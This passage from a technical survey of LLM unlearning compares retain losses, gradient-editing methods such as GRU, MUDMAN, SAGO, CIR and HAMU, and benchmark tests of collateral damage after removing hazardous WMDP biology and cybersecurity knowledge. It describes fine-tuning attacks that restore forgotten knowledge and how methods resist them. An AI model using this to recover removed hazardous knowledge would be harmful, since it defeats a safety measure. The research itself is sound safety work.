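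It is less clear how good the substitute has to be. In *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), replacing a matched neighbour set with general Wikipedia data slightly lowered the average score on neighbouring knowledge, from 0.584 to 0.564 for gradient ascent with a cross-entropy retain loss and from 0.616 to 0.603 with a KL retain loss. *GONE* (2026) tests a method that uses neighbours from a graph of linked facts. Replacing up to 80% of these neighbours with random, distant entities did not lower the score for preserving other knowledge, which was 0.882 with the correct neighbours and 0.894 with the replacements. The remaining 20% may have been enough, or the method may depend little on which neighbours it gets.

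The amount of retain data can also matter less than expected. *RA²* (2026) compared a retain set of 500 Wikipedia passages with smaller sets, whose passages were repeated to keep the amount of training the same. The model scored 56.6% on MMLU with 500 passages and 56.0% with only 25. The lowest score, 52.9%, came with 250 passages, so there was no steady decline. When the retain set shrank to 25 passages, one score for knowledge close to the forget set rose from 41.8% to 51.8%, and another fell from 56.3% to 48.4%. A few passages of general text may be enough to preserve the broad abilities that MMLU measures, but this experiment doesn't show that more of the same text would protect knowledge close to the forget set.

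Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, kept the retained and forgotten subjects well apart. They worked with ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and had Llama 2 7B forget physics, chemistry, biology and earth science in succession. They measured retention on language and social science. Their method inserts a projection after some of the model's layers, which removes chosen directions from the activations. If the rows of a matrix $Q$ are those directions, at right angles to one another and of length 1, the projection is

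$$P=I-Q^{\top}Q$$

To choose the directions, they record the activations $h$ of 200 retain examples and 200 forget examples. They remove the part of the forget activations that lies in the space spanned by the retain activations, then take the main directions of what is left. As a result, $Qh=0$ and $Ph=h$ for each of the 200 retain examples, so the initial projection does not change their activations. Training then adjusts $Q$ with gradient ascent on the forget data and ordinary training on the retain data, which may weaken this guarantee. Activations in Llama 2 7B have 4,096 dimensions, and 200 examples can span at most 200 of them, so knowledge that depends on the other dimensions has no exact protection.

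Wu and colleagues scored each method by the share of ability the model kept on retained subjects minus the share it kept on forgotten subjects, where 1 is ideal. After all four subjects had been unlearned, their method scored 0.905, the best earlier method 0.785, gradient ascent 0.387 and NPO 0.172. Retain data from remote subjects is evidently enough to keep those subjects intact. But the score does not cover knowledge near the forgotten subjects, such as basic medicine, where the SUITE results suggest most of the damage would be.

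Some developers prefer to avoid retain sets. *CURaTE* (2026) counts 6,594 retain examples that other methods needed for experiments on four benchmarks, including 3,800 for TOFU. Collecting good examples takes time, a serious drawback for a company that has to process deletion requests as they arrive.

### Whether the retain set defines what the model forgets

Peleg and colleagues argue that the retain set defines the effective forget set. Forget questions alone fit many rules for what to forget. A model that has seen only questions about the Challenger disaster could learn to fail on the disaster, on everything about the shuttle, on any text with the word "Challenger" or on any question about a number of seconds. The model learns from retain examples which of these rules are too broad. The zero scores on tier 0 and the answers to the letter question are consistent with this explanation.

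The claim is too strong if it means that the data alone determine the outcome. JensUn++ preserved the model's original accuracy on syntactic and lexical questions (36% and 70%) even with the narrow data, which gave no indication that those questions were worth keeping. The choice of loss therefore partly determines what the model forgets and what it keeps. A good retain set also does not guarantee forgetting, since the RMU model still recalled every fact after training on SUITE.

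A developer may not need to list everything a model should keep, which Peleg and colleagues acknowledge is impossible. In their experiments, accuracy on the unseen tiers held up fairly well, which suggests that a list of the kinds of question most at risk can replace a complete one. Software can produce much of this list by masking the names in forget questions and filling in new ones, or by searching for other uses of distinctive words. But the list can only cover kinds of damage that somebody has already noticed. Researchers had been using entity and domain neighbours for some time before Chang and Lee tested sentence structure, and Peleg and colleagues accept that SUITE may also miss some kinds of damage.

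Closely related retain data may also bring back some of the forgotten knowledge. Hu and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless text had this effect, most strongly when the text was related to the forget set. The forget loss counteracts this during unlearning, but nothing does afterward. Peleg and colleagues found no sign of the problem when Llama unlearned their four topics in turn with JensUn++. After the last topic, the model still remembered none of the facts from the first three.

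Those topics had 25 facts each, and people can agree fairly easily on which facts belong to the Challenger disaster. Hazardous biology is much larger and has no agreed boundary. To build a fine-grained retain set for it, a developer would need experts to go through thousands of topics like botulinum toxin and separate the facts a doctor needs from those that would mainly help someone make a weapon.

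## Experiments on gradients: avoiding damage instead of repairing it

A retain loss mostly repairs damage that the forget loss has already done. A KL or JS retain loss does only this, because its gradient starts at zero. Some researchers argue that training should remove the harmful part of each forget update before applying it. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, reason that pretraining has already brought the weights close to their best values, so a careless change is easy to make and hard to undo. They and others edit the forget gradient, usually after comparing it with the gradient on a batch of retain text.

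### Projecting the forget gradient

Let $u$ be the gradient of the forget loss and $r$ the gradient of the retain loss. A training step subtracts $\eta u$ from the weights, which changes the retain loss by about $-\eta\langle u,r\rangle$, so the step does harm when the inner product is negative. The sign is reversed in the theory section because that section used the gradient of the prediction loss on the forget set, which is $-u$ for gradient ascent.

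Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, replace $u$ with the closest vector that does not conflict with $r$:

$$\tilde u=u-\frac{\min(\langle u,r\rangle,\,0)}{\|r\|^2}\,r$$

If the inner product is zero or positive, the formula does not change $u$. If it is negative, the formula removes the part of $u$ that points against $r$, so the result is perpendicular to $r$.

For example, a model with two weights might have retain-loss gradient $r=(2,1)$ and forget-loss gradient $u=(-4,3)$. Their inner product is $-8+3=-5$, so a step of size 0.01 against $u$ raises the retain loss by about 0.05 and lowers the forget loss by about 0.25. Since $\|r\|^2=5$, the formula adds $r$ to $u$ once, giving $(-2,4)$. A step of the same size against this corrected gradient leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order and lowers the forget loss by about 0.20.

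The correction reduces forgetting by a fifth here because the cosine similarity of $u$ and $r$ is $-0.45$. In general, a corrected step keeps a fraction $1-\cos^2$ of the original forgetting. At a cosine of $-0.99$, close to what *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* measured in image networks before grokking, only 2% would remain, and at $-1$ the corrected step is zero.

Wang and colleagues estimate $r$ from small batches, so they keep a running average of recent retain gradients and cap the size of each corrected step. They added the correction to several existing methods and had Llama-2-7B forget 5% or 10% of the authors in TOFU. Model utility was 0.63 before unlearning and about 0.60 to 0.61 in models retrained without those authors.

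| Method | Utility, forget 5% | With GRU | Utility, forget 10% | With GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| GradDiff | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| NPO with cross-entropy | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Forget quality also improved in every row, though at 5% it stayed below the usual threshold of 0.05 for all methods. The cap on step size does not explain the gains, since with the cap alone, gradient ascent still had a utility of zero and NPO's rose only from 0.492 to 0.497.

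GRU helped less on harder material. Wang and colleagues had Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, unlearn the WMDP topics. Its MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 30.3% with NPO and to 37.0% with NPO and GRU. Adding a cross-entropy retain loss raised these scores to 47.2% without GRU and 50.3% with it. On MUSE, the best score for knowledge of the retain set was 30.7, compared with 69.4 for the original model. A method that left the retain loss unchanged at every step would not lose this much, so the first-order argument evidently fails somewhere.

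The optimiser may be part of the reason. The formula assumes plain gradient steps, but Wang and colleagues trained with AdamW, whose first step is nearly the same size for every weight. AdamW would turn the corrected gradient $(-2,4)$ into roughly $(-1,1)$ times the learning rate. The inner product of $(-1,1)$ with $r$ is $-1$, so the retain loss rises again.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, apply the projection to each module of the network separately. A conflict in one module therefore doesn't change the gradient in another, and it is still detected when the gradients in other modules agree. They also add the retain gradient to the corrected forget gradient, so their method still does some repair.

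They tested it on Zephyr-7B, with WMDP's biology papers as the forget set and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. They tuned the methods to forget roughly the same amount and compared MMLU accuracy, which was 59.8% before unlearning. It fell to 25.1%, about the level of guessing, after gradient ascent with a cross-entropy retain loss. It was 51.0% with projection over the whole network and 53.0% with module-by-module projection. WMDP biology accuracy was between 24% and 25% in all three cases.

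In the same comparison, Xiao and colleagues report an MMLU score of 42.1% for GRU with NPO and a cross-entropy retain loss, about eight points lower than Wang and colleagues reported. The two groups may have used different settings. For example, Wang and colleagues trained for 20 steps on WMDP, while Xiao and colleagues used 100 by default. Gaps of a few points between papers are therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

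### Deciding weight by weight

Disruption masking, the main idea in MUDMAN, is stricter than projection. It updates a weight only if the forget and retain gradients for that weight have the same sign:

$$\tilde u_i=\begin{cases}u_i & \text{if } \operatorname{sign}(u_i)=\operatorname{sign}(r_i)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each remaining weight change lowers the retain loss to first order, so the whole step does too. Rescaling each weight's step doesn't change its sign, so this protection should survive an optimiser like AdamW better than projection's does. As in GRU, the retain gradient is a running average over recent batches.

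Sondej and colleagues tested the method on three small models with between 14 million and 1 billion weights. In one task the models had to lose the ability to write Python while keeping general English, and in the other they had to lose knowledge of molecular biology. Besides masking, the full method, MUDMAN, computes the forget gradient on a copy of the model trained to relearn the unwanted material, and rescales that gradient to a constant size. After unlearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the forget set to see how much it relearned. MUDMAN beat an earlier method, TAR, by 40% on this test, and most of the improvement came from the masking.

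Sondej and colleagues limited the damage in advance by discarding any run in which the retain loss rose by more than 0.05 or, in the biology experiment, any run in which MMLU fell by more than one percentage point. Their experiments therefore show that masking permits more lasting forgetting within the same small damage limit, but not how much damage it prevents. They also excluded biology and health questions from their MMLU score, although the earlier results suggest that most of the harm from unlearning biology would be there.

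Sondej and colleagues also tried several alternatives to masking by sign. In one, they used software to tune what share of the weights to update, starting with the least disruptive, and the best share was around half. Masking by sign also updates about half the weights but needs no tuning. In another, they added up the absolute values of the retain gradients, so that a weight whose change helps one text and hurts another would count as risky, but this did worse than masking by sign.

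Xiao and colleagues' own method, SAGO, also compares the signs of the two gradients. Where the signs agree, it uses the forget gradient. Where they disagree, it uses the retain gradient, whereas masking leaves the weight unchanged. The table shows the result of each rule on the two-weight example, with a step size of 0.01 and the two losses weighted equally in SAGO.

| Rule | Edited gradient | Change in retain loss | Change in forget loss |
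|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−4, 3) | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Projection | (−2, 4) | 0 | −0.20 |
| Disruption masking | (0, 3) | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| SAGO | (2, 3) | −0.07 | −0.01 |

The rules that protect the retain loss more also produce less forgetting per step. A developer can make up for this by training for more steps or giving the forget loss more weight, provided that the forget and retain gradients don't become more opposed during training.

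In Xiao and colleagues' tests, SAGO recovered MMLU almost completely. SimNPO with a cross-entropy retain loss reduced Zephyr's score to 26.7% after biology unlearning. Module-by-module projection raised the score to 56.4%, and SAGO raised it to 57.4%, or 96% of the original. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was slightly higher with SAGO (28.2%) than without it (26.1%).

Knowledge close to the forget set recovered much less. On RWKU, Xiao and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 50 famous people at once, with Wikipedia passages about 50 others as the retain set. The original model scored 85.1 on questions about neighbouring subjects. SimNPO with the retain loss scored 44.9, and projection raised this to 53.5. SAGO, the best method, raised it to 56.9, still a third below the original score.

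### Whether careful settings would do as well

*MUDMAN* includes a plot that compares ordinary unlearning with masked unlearning. The retain loss rises in the ordinary run, despite retain training meant to hold it down, but stays low in the masked run. A commenter on *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a LessWrong progress report on the same work, objected to the plot. The commenter wrote that such a large rise in retain loss would make the model much less capable, and that well-chosen hyperparameters should keep the loss almost flat.

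The author who replied agreed in part. A smaller learning rate for the forget loss would let the retain training keep up better, though not perfectly, and would make training take much longer. The plot used the same retain learning rate for both runs and fairly fast training, to make the difference in disruption visible. The author conceded that the plot might give the false impression that the ordinary method always does damage, and suggested claiming instead that masking achieves the same forgetting, with the same damage, for less compute.

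This claim is weaker than saying that repair cannot work, and it fits the other evidence better. Peleg and colleagues' JensUn uses an ordinary retain loss and did little damage at a well-chosen weight, though it had only 25 facts to remove. Nobody in the exchange measured how much extra compute a gentler learning rate would need, so the size of masking's advantage is unknown.

The author was also unsure whether a fair comparison should hold constant the compute, the damage or the amount of forgetting. The choice matters a good deal. MUDMAN's experiments limit the damage, while Xiao and colleagues match the forgetting. Wang and colleagues do neither in their main tables, but in a separate test they blended each unlearned model's weights with the original weights until utility reached a chosen level. With utility fixed at 0.44 on the small model Phi-1.5, adding GRU to gradient ascent raised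 the logarithm of forget quality from −22.0 to −8.6. A retrained model scores zero, so GRU improved forgetting for the same amount of damage but was still far from the goal.

### Removing shared representations first

Filters that work on weights use the retain gradient to predict where damage will occur. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) tested this prediction by making a small Llama model forget that the capital of France is Paris. They used a sentence about the capital of Italy to find the harmful updates, then measured the damage to a sentence about Spain. When they masked individual weights, the damage to the Spanish fact was 33% as large as the intended effect on a rewording of the French fact. When they masked whole rows and columns of the weight matrix, the damage was only 5% as large.

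Rows and columns work better because a layer's gradient for each token is the product of the vectors $h$ and $\delta$ from the theory section, so shared features in either vector produce stripes across the matrix. Many of those features relate to the sentence's form. Sondej and Yang found that the updates for "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of Spain is Madrid" had a cosine similarity of 0.84. The similarity between the updates for the English sentence about France and its translation was only 0.54 for German and 0.04 for Portuguese. This agrees with Chang and Lee's finding that unlearning harms performance on questions with the same sentence structure.

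CIR removes the shared features before computing the update:

1. Run the model on the forget text, and record $h$ and $\delta$ for each trained MLP (the parts of the network where most factual knowledge seems to be stored).
2. Find the average of each set of vectors and its principal components, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most. Sondej and Yang use 24 components for the activations and 36 for the gradients.
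3. Subtract from each vector its part along those directions.
4. Multiply the cleaned vectors to get the weight update, and if desired also train on a retain batch.

The method recomputes the directions after every pass through the data. Suppose two facts produce activations $(3,1,0)$ and $(3,0,1)$, where the first entry represents their shared sentence form. Their cosine similarity is 0.9, so an update for one strongly affects the other. With the first entry set to zero, they become $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, which have no overlap.

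Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biology facts and 165 cybersecurity facts from WMDP, each written as three short sentences. The retain set was web text on biology or computing. They compared CIR with GradDiff and with Circuit Breakers, a method that pushes the model's activations on harmful text away from their original directions. CIR also uses a new forget loss that acts on the output of each MLP. To test whether the knowledge was gone, they fine-tuned each unlearned model on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%.

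CIR lowered post-attack accuracy 80 times as much as Circuit Breakers on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. These ratios are large partly because Circuit Breakers had almost no effect. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so Circuit Breakers lowered it by at most 1.25 points on biology.

Sondej and Yang also state that CIR disrupts general performance 30 times less, but that figure comes from their stopping rules. They stopped CIR runs when the loss on WikiText had risen by 0.1%, and runs of the other methods when it had risen by 3%. Under the 0.1% limit, the other methods lowered accuracy on the targeted knowledge by at most one point, which is better evidence that CIR does less damage for a given amount of forgetting. However, WikiText is general text, so its loss would barely rise if the model lost harmless knowledge of virology.

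Sondej and Yang ran a smaller experiment to measure separately the effects of removing shared features from the vectors and of using the new loss. They used no retain training, allowed the loss to rise by 0.5%, and trained on the middle layers that worked best. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after the attack was 57.2% with the Circuit Breakers loss alone, 43.7% when they also removed the shared features, and 37.4% with the new loss as well. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing the shared features.

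They also argue that preventing damage makes the forgetting last longer. In 50 runs on the cybersecurity questions, an attacker's fine-tuning could undo forgetting that happened after the retain loss had risen by 0.1%, but not forgetting from before that point. They suggest that the fine-tuning repairs the general features that unlearning broke, and the unwanted knowledge returns with them.

### How much forgetting a step allows

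Even an ideal edit cannot separate two gradients that point almost the same way. *How Hard Can It Be?* applies this limit to each training step through a method called HAMU. The developer sets a minimum amount of forgetting and a maximum step length, and HAMU finds the step that raises the retain loss least within those limits. The paper uses gradients of the prediction loss on both the forget and retain sets, so here a positive inner product means conflict.

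When the two gradients have a positive cosine similarity $s$, a step that does not raise the retain loss can achieve at most $\sqrt{1-s^2}$ of the forgetting that an unrestricted step of the same length could. This maximum is 87% when $s$ is 0.5 and 14% when $s$ is 0.99. Projection achieves only $1-s^2$ because it also shortens the step. If the developer demands more than the maximum, damage to the retain set is unavoidable and HAMU stops.

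The first tests used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The forget set began as images from one class, and the researchers replaced a growing share of them with images from the rest of the data. The measured inner product rose almost linearly with that share. With three-quarters replaced, gradient ascent made the model worse on both the forget and retain data. Only HAMU made real progress on either forgetting or retention without doing worse on the other. When the researchers replaced all the images and switched off the stopping rule, even HAMU raised the retain loss.

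They also tested Llama-2-7B-chat on a version of TOFU. The average inner product was $4.0\times10^{-4}$ normally, and $6.1\times10^{-4}$ when the retain set contained paraphrases of the forget data. Only HAMU and GradDiff both raised the forget loss and lowered the retain loss, and HAMU did more of both. As the Challenger experiments showed, though, a lower retain loss doesn't rule out collateral forgetting.

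One variant of HAMU requires the retain loss to fall at every step, but in this test it rose slightly because the steps were too long for the first-order approximation to hold. A smaller learning rate fixed the problem, so the LessWrong commenter's point about settings also applies to preventive methods.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, use projection the other way round, to make repair safer. They split the retain set into a *remote* part and an *adjacent* part that resembles the forget set. If the forget set is one type of animal, for example, the adjacent part might contain similar animals. In the first stage, they raise the forget loss $L_f$ while holding the remote loss $L_{\text{rem}}$ at its original value $L_{\text{rem}}^0$, by minimising

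$$-L_f+\lambda\,(L_{\text{rem}}-L_{\text{rem}}^0)+\frac{\mu}{2}\,(L_{\text{rem}}-L_{\text{rem}}^0)^2$$

This is called an augmented Lagrangian. The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero and grows while the remote loss is too high, much as in PDU. The squared term, with a fixed strength $\mu$, adds another penalty. The first stage leaves out the adjacent examples because their gradients conflict with forgetting, so the model gets worse at them.

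The second stage trains on the adjacent examples to restore them. It first removes from each update the parts that point along the forget and remote gradients, so that the average loss on those two sets should stay the same. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the average did stay the same, but accuracy on the forget set went back up. Suppose four forgotten examples each have a loss of 3, so the model gives each right answer a probability of about 5%. If two of the losses fall to 0.1 and the other two rise to 5.9, the average is still 3, but the model now gives two of the right answers a probability of about 90%.

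Cheng and colleagues fix this by also penalising changes in the whole distribution of losses, which they measure with the Wasserstein-2 distance. To compute it, they sort the old and new losses, pair them in order and take the root mean square of the differences. In the example the distance is 2.9, so the penalty would resist a change that does not show up in the average. GRU has the same weakness because it also protects only an average.

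### Dependence on the retain batch

Projection, masking, SAGO and HAMU all use the retain gradient to determine what to protect, so, like the retain loss, they can miss anything the retain examples don't cover. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GRU relies critically on the quality of the retain data. In Xiao and colleagues' results, MMLU recovered almost fully but neighbouring facts did not, as one would expect from this limitation, even though the RWKU retain set did contain passages about famous people.

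Wang and colleagues offer a partial way around this problem. For each batch of forget examples, their variant TRU uses the rest of the forget set as the retain data, since unlearning one fact should not require damaging the others. When Llama-2-7B forgot 10% of the fictitious authors in TOFU with no retain set, its utility was 0.47 with TRU and 0.29 with NPO. TRU's score is still well below the original 0.63, and the forget set is an odd guide to what a model should keep.

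CIR depends on retain data less than the others, because it finds the directions to protect in the forget text itself. When Sondej and Yang ran it without retain training, still limiting the rise in WikiText loss to 0.1%, accuracy after the attack was 51% on biology and 41% on cybersecurity, which they describe as worse than with retain training. CIR assumes that whatever is common in the forget text is harmless. That is reasonable for separate facts, but Sondej and Yang warn that it may fail for tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose features could be common across many texts.

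A developer who controls pretraining can avoid later repair. Igor Shilov and colleagues proposed selective gradient masking (SGTM) in 2025. They reserve some of the model's weights for the unwanted subject and update only those weights when the training text is labeled as belonging to that subject. At the end of training they set the reserved weights to zero. The developer has to choose the subject before training begins and label enough of the text, so the method cannot help with a deletion request made after training.

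## Benchmark tests of general knowledge and reasoning after unlearning

Most unlearning papers report a single score for general ability, usually accuracy on MMLU. In some experiments, that score drops to chance even with a retain loss. In others, it barely changes even though the model loses knowledge close to the forgotten subject or the ability to reason step by step.

### MMLU scores near the level of guessing

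In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) unlearned the biology part of WMDP from two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. They ran gradient ascent and NPO each with no retain loss, with a cross-entropy retain loss, and with a KL retain loss. Their retain set came from Wikidata, an online database of facts. They also tested RMU, which has its own retain loss. The table gives accuracy in percent, and random guessing would score 25.

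| Method | Llama, MMLU | Llama, WMDP biology | Zephyr, MMLU | Zephyr, WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 57.4 | 67.3 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.8 | 25.1 | 23.9 | 25.1 |
| Gradient ascent with cross-entropy | 26.8 | 26.5 | 24.7 | 25.5 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 26.9 | 26.5 | 23.9 | 25.1 |
| NPO | 27.7 | 25.3 | 23.0 | 24.7 |
| NPO with cross-entropy | 30.0 | 26.4 | 23.5 | 24.9 |
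| NPO with KL | 28.4 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 25.0 |
| RMU | 55.2 | 27.2 | 54.3 | 31.0 |

The retain losses did very little to preserve benchmark scores. The best combination, cross-entropy with NPO on Llama, kept 5 of the 32 points that the original model had scored above chance. On Zephyr, no combination kept any of the points above chance. RMU lost only one or two points.

These scores depend on the experimental settings as much as on the methods. In the GRU experiments, NPO with a cross-entropy retain loss left Zephyr at 47.2% on MMLU, twice what Pan and Wang measured. Results for gradient ascent with cross-entropy vary just as widely. Xiao and colleagues measured 25.1% on Zephyr, close to Pan and Wang's 24.7%, but *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reported 50.8%. More thorough forgetting in the lower-scoring runs does not explain most of that gap, because the model that scored 50.8% on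 MMLU scored only 27.6% on the biology questions. The runs differed, or may have differed, in learning rate, training length and retain text, and any of these could matter.

Ling and colleagues also tested JensUn, which had done little damage when Llama unlearned 25 facts about the Challenger disaster. When they used it to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity text, MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 24.0% on Zephyr and from 72.9% to 26.1% on Qwen3-8B. They may have tuned it less carefully than its inventors would have, but good results on a small, tidy forget set evidently don't carry over automatically to a large one.

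### What a multiple-choice score can detect

A score near 25% is a reliable sign of serious damage, but it doesn't show that the knowledge has gone. Pan and Wang found that Llama got 25.7% of the WMDP biology questions right after gradient ascent with cross-entropy. For each question it got wrong, they told the model so, removed the option it had chosen and asked again. It then answered 66.8% of those questions correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three remaining options.

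One plausible explanation is that the unlearned model chose the same letter for almost every question, and its knowledge reappeared once that letter was no longer available. Pan and Wang did not repeat the experiment on MMLU, so it is unknown how much general knowledge a model that scores 25% retains, though it probably retains some.

A steady MMLU score is weaker evidence that a model is unharmed. The test covers 57 subjects, so if a model fell from 65% to guessing on one of them, its average over subjects would drop by only about 0.7 points, less than the one or two points that researchers routinely treat as marginal. The test also doesn't require the model to write. In Ling and colleagues' comparison, GradDiff left Zephyr with most of its original MMLU score (50.8%) but reduced its score on a TruthfulQA measure of truthfulness from 34.8 to 0.0.

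### Ordinary questions close to the forgotten subject

Ling and colleagues ask whether a model can still answer a harmless question when something about the forgotten subject appears beside it. They use three tests, all of which keep an MMLU question and its right answer and change only the surroundings:

- **Perturbed MMLU** inserts material related to the forget set into the question itself, much as Thaker and colleagues did with wrong answers.
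- **WMDP then MMLU** puts a WMDP question before the MMLU question and scores only the answer to the MMLU question.
- **Bio-MNCP** puts a short cue before the question, in a harmless version and a version that sounds close to hazardous biology. The score below is accuracy with the hazardous-sounding cue.

The next table shows the results for Zephyr, in percent, averaged over ten runs. RMU-LAT adds adversarial training to RMU to make the forgetting harder to undo.

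| Method | MMLU | Perturbed MMLU | WMDP then MMLU | Bio-MNCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| GradDiff | 50.8 | 47.3 | 27.1 | 41.1 |
| RMU | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 50.2 |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 | 42.3 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 56.7 |

RMU-LAT has the highest MMLU score of the unlearned models compared here, 0.6 points below the original model. With a single WMDP question in front of the MMLU question, RMU-LAT's accuracy falls to chance, while the original model loses about two points. On Qwen3-8B, the standard MMLU test revealed more of the damage. RMU-LAT lowered the score from 72.9% to 58.6% on the standard test, and from 73.0% to 46.9% with a WMDP question in front.

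Pan and Wang found the same weakness in simulated conversations. A program posed as a user, asked the model several questions, told it the right answers and then asked one MMLU question. When the earlier questions were about sociology, the RMU version of Llama scored about 61% on the MMLU question. When they were about WMDP biology, it scored 22.95%, whether they were multiple-choice or open-ended. The identical scores suggest that the model was giving the same letter every time. Zephyr's score fell from 54.3% to about 25%. The scores probably drop because the model still draws on the scrambled activations from the hazardous text when it reads the next question.

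WMDP's questions cover the neighbours and precursors of dangerous knowledge, which a biology student might well ask about, so having just asked about hazardous biology is a weak reason to give a user worse answers. The model also gets an unrelated question wrong rather than refusing to answer.

Ling and colleagues blame RMU's random target, which later layers never had to interpret in normal use. Their own method, RA², sends the activations somewhere more familiar:

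1. Run retain text through the model and pick 5,000 activations, spread as widely as possible, as anchors.
2. For each token of forget text, find the three nearest anchors and pull the token's activations towards them, giving the closest anchor the most weight.
3. At a slightly later layer, hold the activations on retain text close to the original model's, as RMU does.

They then reversed the sign in step 2, so that training pushed the activations away from the anchors, and changed nothing else. The pushed and pulled models scored almost the same on the standard tests of forgetting and general ability, with 29.5% and 29.3% on biology and 57.1% and 56.6% on MMLU. With a WMDP question in front, the pushed model scored 24.0% and the pulled one 43.0%.

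Lowering the weight of the retain loss from 260 to 80 also had little effect on MMLU, which fell from 56.6% to 55.3%, but the score after a WMDP question fell from 43.0% to 29.3%. Without any retain loss, both scores fell to about 27%. A developer who chose the weight by MMLU alone would see little reason to prefer the larger value. Even with RA², the model lost about a quarter of its original score after a WMDP question. RA²'s written answers matched the correct ones better than RMU's did, but the evidence for RA² comes from its inventors.

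### Searching for lost knowledge

All of these tests start from existing questions. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, generate new ones for each unlearned model. They call a question a *knowledge hole* if it is well formed, the original model answers it well but the unlearned model answers it badly, and the forget set does not contain the answer.

They look in two places. For *adjacent* knowledge, a language model takes keywords from each forget example and writes harmless open-ended questions about them. If the example explains how to mix two substances into a bomb, a question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking. For *latent* knowledge, they train another model, Llama-2-7B, by reinforcement learning to write questions that the unlearned model fails. A judge model sets the reward:

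- An invalid question earns 0.
- A valid question that draws gibberish earns 10.
- Any other valid question earns between 0 and 9, with more for a worse reply.

Training includes bonuses for variety because the question writer could otherwise keep repeating one successful question. Ko and colleagues collect every question that scored 10 and use GPT-4o mini to discard those that are invalid or answerable from the forget set. They then thin out near-duplicates.

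The experiment used 50 harmful examples, on subjects such as drugs and weapons, to test three methods on Mistral-7B-Instruct, with 817 TruthfulQA questions as the retain set. LLMU, from Yao and colleagues, combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set and random replies to harmful prompts. For RMU, the experiment used the Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had released. A judge scored every reply from 1 to 10. The table gives the percentage that scored 1, which usually means the reply was incomplete or meaningless.

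| Method | MMLU before | MMLU after | Adjacent questions scored 1 | Latent questions scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 53.5 | 51.2 | 38.5 | 89.4 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 53.5 | 51.6 | 75.2 | 89.4 |
| NPO with cross-entropy | 53.5 | 53.6 | 31.7 | 82.3 |
| RMU | 58.5 | 57.4 | 45.7 | 98.7 |

The original models never scored 1 on the adjacent questions and scored 1 on at most 1% of the latent questions. MMLU scores fell by at most 2.3 points after unlearning, except after NPO, when they rose slightly.

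The 98.7% in the latent column shows that the unlearned model's failures repeat, not that it fails almost every question, because the search kept only questions the model had already failed. For RMU, the figure is based on 75 questions left from an initial 1,627. These questions may also be closer to the forgotten subject than "latent" suggests. Ko and colleagues found them about as similar to one another as the adjacent questions were, and suspect that the search stayed near biology. One question asked how virology relates to fields such as medicine and biochemistry.

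The adjacent column is better evidence because its questions did not depend on the model's mistakes. They all come from keywords in harmful text, which ordinary users mention less often, but a model that gives useless replies to a third or more of them has lost some ability that its MMLU score does not measure.

Ko and colleagues also tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again from the start. The new retain set held 600 latent questions, 100 adjacent ones and 117 from TruthfulQA, the same total as before. With LLMU, the share of adjacent questions scored 1 fell from 38.5% to 8.1% in the first round, then rose to 65.2% and fell to 27.6% in the next two. After each round, a new search found more latent questions, and the model scored 1 on 87% to 95% of them. The 600 latent questions in the retain set barely recovered, with their average score rising from 1.1 to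 2.2.

Part of the first round's improvement came from testing the model on questions it had trained on, since the 100 adjacent questions were taken from the 161 in the test set. Replacing 700 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions may also have weakened the protection of everything else. The experiment is small, but like the earlier results on retain data, it suggests that adding examples the model previously failed on does not reliably prevent failures on other examples.

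### Predicting the damage in advance

Measuring the knowledge a model loses to unlearning takes a lot of compute, because the developer has to run the unlearning first. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tried to predict the damage from the texts alone. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. After unlearning each set, they measured how much the model's perplexity had risen on the forget set, on other passages from the same topic and on passages from the other nine topics. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

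With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity rose by a factor of 5.2 on the forget set, 3.8 on the same topic and 2.4 on other topics. The damage shrank with distance from the forget set in all six combinations of model and method, though NPO and UNDIAL changed perplexity much less than gradient ascent did. Su and colleagues then wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages to test the Llama models unlearned with gradient ascent. Accuracy dropped by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. The drop on other topics was nearly a third of the drop on the forget set, where the model still answered 52.1% of the questions correctly.

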